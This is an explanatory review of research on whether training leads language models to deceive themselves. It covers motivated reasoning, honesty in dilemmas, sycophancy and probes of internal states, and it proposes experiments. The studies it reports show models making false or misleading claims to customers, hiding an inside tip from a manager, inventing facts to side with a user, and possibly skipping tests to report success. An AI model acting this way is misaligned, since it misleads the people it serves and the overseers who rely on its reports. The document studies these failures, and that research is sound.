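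Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (working towards a conclusion fixed in advance). The average rating rose in all five settings. One of the two researchers rated 50 responses by hand and gave the same score as Gemini in 27 cases and a score within one point in 46. Small models used as monitors sometimes accepted the justifications.

The trend is clear, but Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs. In four of the settings, the prompt asked the model for its own view before it considered the principles, which encourages the model to justify that view afterward. A stricter prompt made the model more obedient, but its obedience still declined with training in most settings.

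The judge may also have marked some reasoning as motivated simply because it led to a forbidden answer, since the judge could see the principles and its ratings rose closely with disobedience. The researcher who checked its scores could have done the same. Asking the judge to rate arguments with the conclusion removed would help to separate bad reasoning from disobedience.

Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, which is text that misreports how a model reached its answer. If a model's thinking was biased but it reported that thinking accurately, this would come close to self-deception. Their experiment shows reasoning biased towards a rewarded answer, but not whether the model believed it.

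In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for signs that three small open models reached an answer before writing out their reasoning. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an expert's opinion, and called the reasoning motivated if the model switched to the hinted option. They kept only cases in which the written reasoning never mentioned the hint, and trained a probe, a type of classifier, on the model's internal activity.

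Before the model wrote any reasoning, the probe could predict fairly well whether the model would switch. Given one case that turned out to be motivated and one that did not, the probe ranked them correctly 65 to 82 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The bias was therefore partly in place before the reasoning began.

In one model, a probe could also identify which option the hint had named. In one test, its accuracy was 99 per cent at the start of the reasoning, fell in the middle to near the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and rose to 95 per cent near the end. This shows that the hint remained available to the model, but not that the model still represented its original answer as the true one. Switching to an expert's answer can also be sensible. The experiment involved no reward, so it provides little evidence about the effects of training.

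*Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, by Papirus, describes an episode from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model released in February 2026. Training had supplied a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. The model repeatedly worked out that the answer was 24 and then wrote 48, a pattern Anthropic calls answer thrashing. In this episode, training changed the answer the model wrote but not its calculation. If training had made the model deceive itself, the calculation should also have come out at 48.

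### Longer reasoning and honesty

*Think Before You Lie*, a March 2026 study by Ann Yuan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, found that more reasoning made models more honest, although the opposite might be expected if models reason towards convenient answers. The researchers gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something. In one, a manager praises someone for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost that person a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model had to recommend either owning up or accepting the praise.

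When models answered immediately, they favoured the honest option about 80 per cent of the time. Reasoning first made them more likely to choose it, and the effect generally grew as the researchers asked for more sentences of reasoning, up to 64. The pattern held across several sizes of three open model families, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3. Reasoning also made Gemini 3 Flash more honest, but the amount made almost no difference.

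The two results may differ because of how the models were trained. Howe and Carroll trained their model to reach a particular answer, whereas Yuan and colleagues used models with ordinary training, which may well have favoured honesty. Longer reasoning may make a model more likely to give whatever answer its training made most natural. Neither study tests this idea, though Yuan and colleagues ask whether training explains why deceptive answers are fragile.

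They doubt that the gain in honesty comes from the arguments in the reasoning. They cut off the model's reasoning just before its decision and had Gemini 3 Flash predict what it would recommend. Gemini correctly predicted 97 per cent of the honest recommendations but only 53 per cent of the deceptive ones, which they describe as no better than chance.

The content of the reasoning may explain more than Yuan and colleagues' description suggests. Half of the passages in the sample ended in a deceptive recommendation and half in an honest one, so a prediction of deception was right about 95 per cent of the time (53 out of every 56). About half of the deceptive recommendations followed reasoning that contained readable warning signs, and the rest followed reasoning that seemed to be leading to an honest answer.

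Their own explanation is based on the geometry of the model's internal states. Each state is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. They propose that the points leading to honest answers form a larger and more stable region than those leading to deceptive ones, so a model whose state shifts as it reasons is more likely to end up in the honest region. When they reworded a dilemma, ran the model again or added random noise to its internal activity, deceptive answers changed to honest ones more often than the reverse.

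Much of that difference could arise without any special geometry. If a model chose honestly in 80 per cent of runs on every dilemma, running it again would reverse 80 per cent of its deceptive answers and only 20 per cent of its honest ones, because honest answers were more common.

In a more direct test, researchers blended the internal states from pairs of runs that had ended in the same recommendation. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the answer stayed the same throughout the blending for all 192 honest pairs and for 161 of 192 deceptive pairs. In a small Qwen model, it stayed the same for every pair of both kinds until the researchers added noise. The geometric account is plausible for some models but not yet well established.

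Yuan and colleagues contrast their models with people, citing experiments by Valerio Capraro and others in which time pressure made people more honest. However, a 2019 meta-analysis by Nils Köbis and colleagues found that encouraging people to rely on intuition led more of them to lie when the lie harmed nobody in particular, but made no clear difference when it harmed an identifiable person. When a lie has no particular victim, deliberation therefore seems to make people more honest, as it did the models.

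The tasks also differ, because people in these experiments could usually earn money by lying, whereas the models advised someone else and had no raise of their own at stake. A fairer comparison would be with people giving advice on the same dilemmas. The dilemmas state all the relevant facts, so they test what a model recommends but not whether reasoning would distort its beliefs about something uncertain.

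### Claims that stop following the facts

In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that training on human feedback could make models better at persuading evaluators that wrong answers were right. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens to a model's beliefs during this training. The paper uses "bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, to mean speech that is indifferent to truth.

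In the main experiment, models played a shop assistant. A customer wanted a product with a certain feature, and the assistant's records showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or did not mention the feature. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature, before and after training for user satisfaction.

| What the records showed | Before training | After training |
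|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Evaluators gave top marks to more than 80 per cent of the trained model's responses. To estimate what a model believed, Liang and colleagues asked it a separate multiple-choice question and noted the probability it gave to each answer. The estimated beliefs remained more accurate than the model's claims. The researchers concluded that training had mainly made the model less committed to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

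They summarise the change in a Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability a model gives to a statement and whether it asserts that statement. An index near 0 means the model's claims depend closely on its beliefs, and an index near 1 means they hardly do. A model that always asserted what it disbelieved would also score 0, so Liang and colleagues check whether r is positive or negative. Training raised the index by 0.285.

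A higher index does not necessarily mean indifference. Suppose a model gives five statements a 90 per cent chance of being true, four a 10 per cent chance and one a 1 per cent chance. If it asserts only the first five, the index is almost 0. If it strictly follows a rule of asserting anything with more than a 5 per cent chance of being true, it asserts all but the last statement, and the index is about 0.61.

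Training may therefore have lowered the model's threshold for making a claim without making its beliefs less accurate, which is the kind of change Pinker thought selection should produce. The table fits this reading, because even after training the assistant was more likely to claim a feature the product had than one it lacked.

False assurances rose somewhat more when the records did not mention the feature than when they showed it was missing. We would expect this if ignorance made a convenient claim easier to make. But the experimenters decided what the assistant knew, so the study cannot show whether the assistant would have chosen to remain ignorant.

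Training also increased statements that were literally true but misleading, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. After training, these statements harmed customers more than any other kind of misleading language the researchers measured. In a wider set of 2,400 scenarios, prompting models to reason before answering increased both such statements and empty rhetoric. A model can evidently recommend honesty in someone else's dilemma and still mislead people when it is selling something. Human raters agreed poorly on which responses were misleading, so these scores are less reliable than the figures for plainly false claims.

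### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with a user instead of telling the truth. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that training models to be warm can make them more sycophantic and less accurate. Someone who wants to please a listener has a reason to reach the listener's conclusion, so sycophancy is a natural place to look for convenient reasoning.

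Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tested six models on about 3,000 questions with right answers and about 3,000 without. They first recorded each model's answer to a neutral question, then added a suggestion from the user or from "a Stanford professor". On questions with a right answer, the suggestion was always wrong. The table shows how often models that had first answered correctly switched to the professor's suggestion.

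| Model | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.9% | 20.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| o3-mini | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Reasoning made every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet less likely to accept a wrong suggestion. When reasoning did lead a model to accept one, it often contained arithmetic mistakes, invented facts or contradictions that supported the suggestion. On questions of opinion, the model tended to leave out opposing arguments. All six models are old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may behave differently.

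Feng and colleagues also tracked the internal leanings of three open models and found that the leanings could shift towards or away from the suggestion during the reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes detected signs of the outcome before the reasoning began, but their predictions were far from certain, so the two findings are compatible. A model may start with a leaning and then strengthen or abandon it.

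More capable models can be less safe. In *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026), stronger models followed wrong hints more often than weaker ones on a set of hard mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 never followed them on the hard problems, but did so in 24 to 32 per cent of cases on easier ones. The paper's explanation is that building a plausible path to a wrong answer takes skill, which GPT-3.5 lacked on the hard problems.

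Changing an answer is sometimes reasonable rather than sycophantic. A model that is unsure has good reason to take an expert's opinion seriously, and in Feng and colleagues' study models yielded more often when their first answer was wrong. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that discouraging agreement can stop models from revising their answers when they should. A test for bias therefore needs to compare a model's response with what the new information justified.

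The arithmetic mistakes are the finding most suggestive of self-deception. A person who wants a certain total may add up the figures wrongly and then believe the result. But the researchers did not check whether a model used its wrong figure for other purposes, so it is unclear whether the model relied on the figure or merely produced a sentence that made the suggested answer look right.

### What it takes to show a belief

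*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, a September 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Yakov Shkolnikov, explains why such evidence is insufficient. He tested two 2026 models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one experiment, he told a model to secretly choose one of ten options and reply only that it had done so. When he later asked what it had chosen, its answers varied across the ten options from run to run.

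The model had made no secret choice, because every run contained exactly the same text until he asked the question, which left the model in the same state each time. When he wrote a secret choice into the prompt, the model later gave that option about 99.9 per cent of the probability. Models can therefore retain a fact, but a later answer does not prove that they held one before the question, because the question itself changes the model's state and may produce the belief expressed in the answer.

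False answers can also arise by chance, because models usually pick their words partly at random. Shkolnikov showed the models a factual record and measured which answer they favoured before they answered. When the settings allowed false answers, about one in five answers was false, including some from models that had favoured the truth.

Even a regular pattern of errors is weak evidence that a model has a hidden aim. Wu and colleagues asked models whether one entity could contact another. The models made more mistakes on some kinds of route than on others, which Wu and colleagues took as a sign of such an aim. Shkolnikov points out that some routes may be harder to work out. To establish an aim, researchers have to show that a model favours a falsehood because it will mislead someone.

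He did this by varying what the listener knew. A model played a trader who had acted on an inside tip and then had to report to a manager. Its preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 higher in Qwen when the manager did not know about the tip than when the manager did. This difference depended heavily on how he worded the question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with a positively worded question, but only 8 points and 1 point with a negatively worded one.

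Shkolnikov argues that anyone who claims a model has deceptive aims of its own must also have evidence that the aims did not come from the prompt or from training. He knows of no experiment that provides it. This requirement is too strict for self-deception in Trivers's sense, because Trivers holds that natural selection gave people the tendency. A habit that a model acquired from training would be the closest parallel to that inherited tendency.

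His other demands do apply, and none of these studies meets them for self-deception. Liang and colleagues come closest to comparing belief with behaviour. They wrote the missing feature into the assistant's records, so the model had access to the fact, as it did when Shkolnikov wrote a secret choice into the prompt. But their evidence suggests that the model's beliefs stayed roughly accurate while its claims changed, which is the opposite of self-deception. Howe and Carroll did not measure beliefs. Mirtaheri and Belkin read the model's internal activity before it answered, which avoids the problem of questioning it later, but their probe predicted whether the model would follow a hint, not what it believed.

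High scores on honesty tests cannot rule out self-deception either. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial digest of Anthropic's results for the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 95.4 per cent on MASK, which compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers when asked neutrally. A model that had come to believe a convenient falsehood would give the same answer both times and pass.

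### An experiment that could find it

Avoidance of information is easier to test for than false belief, because researchers can see whether a model checked the evidence. They could train several copies of a coding assistant, let each test its programs without penalty, and reward reports of success more than reports of failure. For half of the copies, the grader would also read the reasoning and penalise any claim of success that contradicted a failed test. If Trivers's logic applies to training, these copies should learn to skip the test more often than the others, especially on programs that are likely to fail.

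To measure how often an assistant skips tests for no strategic reason, the researchers could reward another group of copies equally for accurate reports of good and bad results. If copies skipped more tests only when they were penalised for knowingly lying, the researchers would have shown strategic ignorance without deciding what the model believed.

To look for false belief, researchers need a second task that depends on the same fact. Suppose they reward a language model working as a shop assistant for telling customers that a phone supports 5G when its records list only 4G. The model later has to choose network settings for the phone, which work only if they match what the phone supports. The table gives the simplest prediction for each explanation.

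| Explanation | Tells a customer who cannot check | Tells a customer who already knows | Chooses settings for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | 5G | 4G | 4G |
| Indifference to truth | 5G | 5G | 4G |
| False belief | 5G | 5G | 5G |

Wrong settings alone would not show that reward had distorted the assistant's beliefs, because training might have made it worse at reading its records. The researchers could reward other copies for denying that phones have 5G when they do. If reward distorts belief, the two groups should make opposite mistakes when choosing settings, and both should still correctly read facts they weren't rewarded for misstating.

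Researchers could then use a probe to read how the model represents the phone before anyone asks about it. They would also need to change that representation directly and check that both the claim and the settings change with it. Otherwise, they could not be sure that the probe had found the information that guides the model's behaviour. If the probe still found the correct record while the assistant made the false claim and chose the wrong settings, that would lend some support to the two-representation account.

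To connect any false belief with Trivers's hypothesis, the researchers would also have to vary how easily the grader could catch a knowing lie. The belief should become more common as lying becomes riskier, as long as honest reports still earn less reward than sincere mistakes. The researchers would need several training runs for each condition, since a single run could drift either way, and they would have to keep the settings task out of training because it would reward accurate beliefs.
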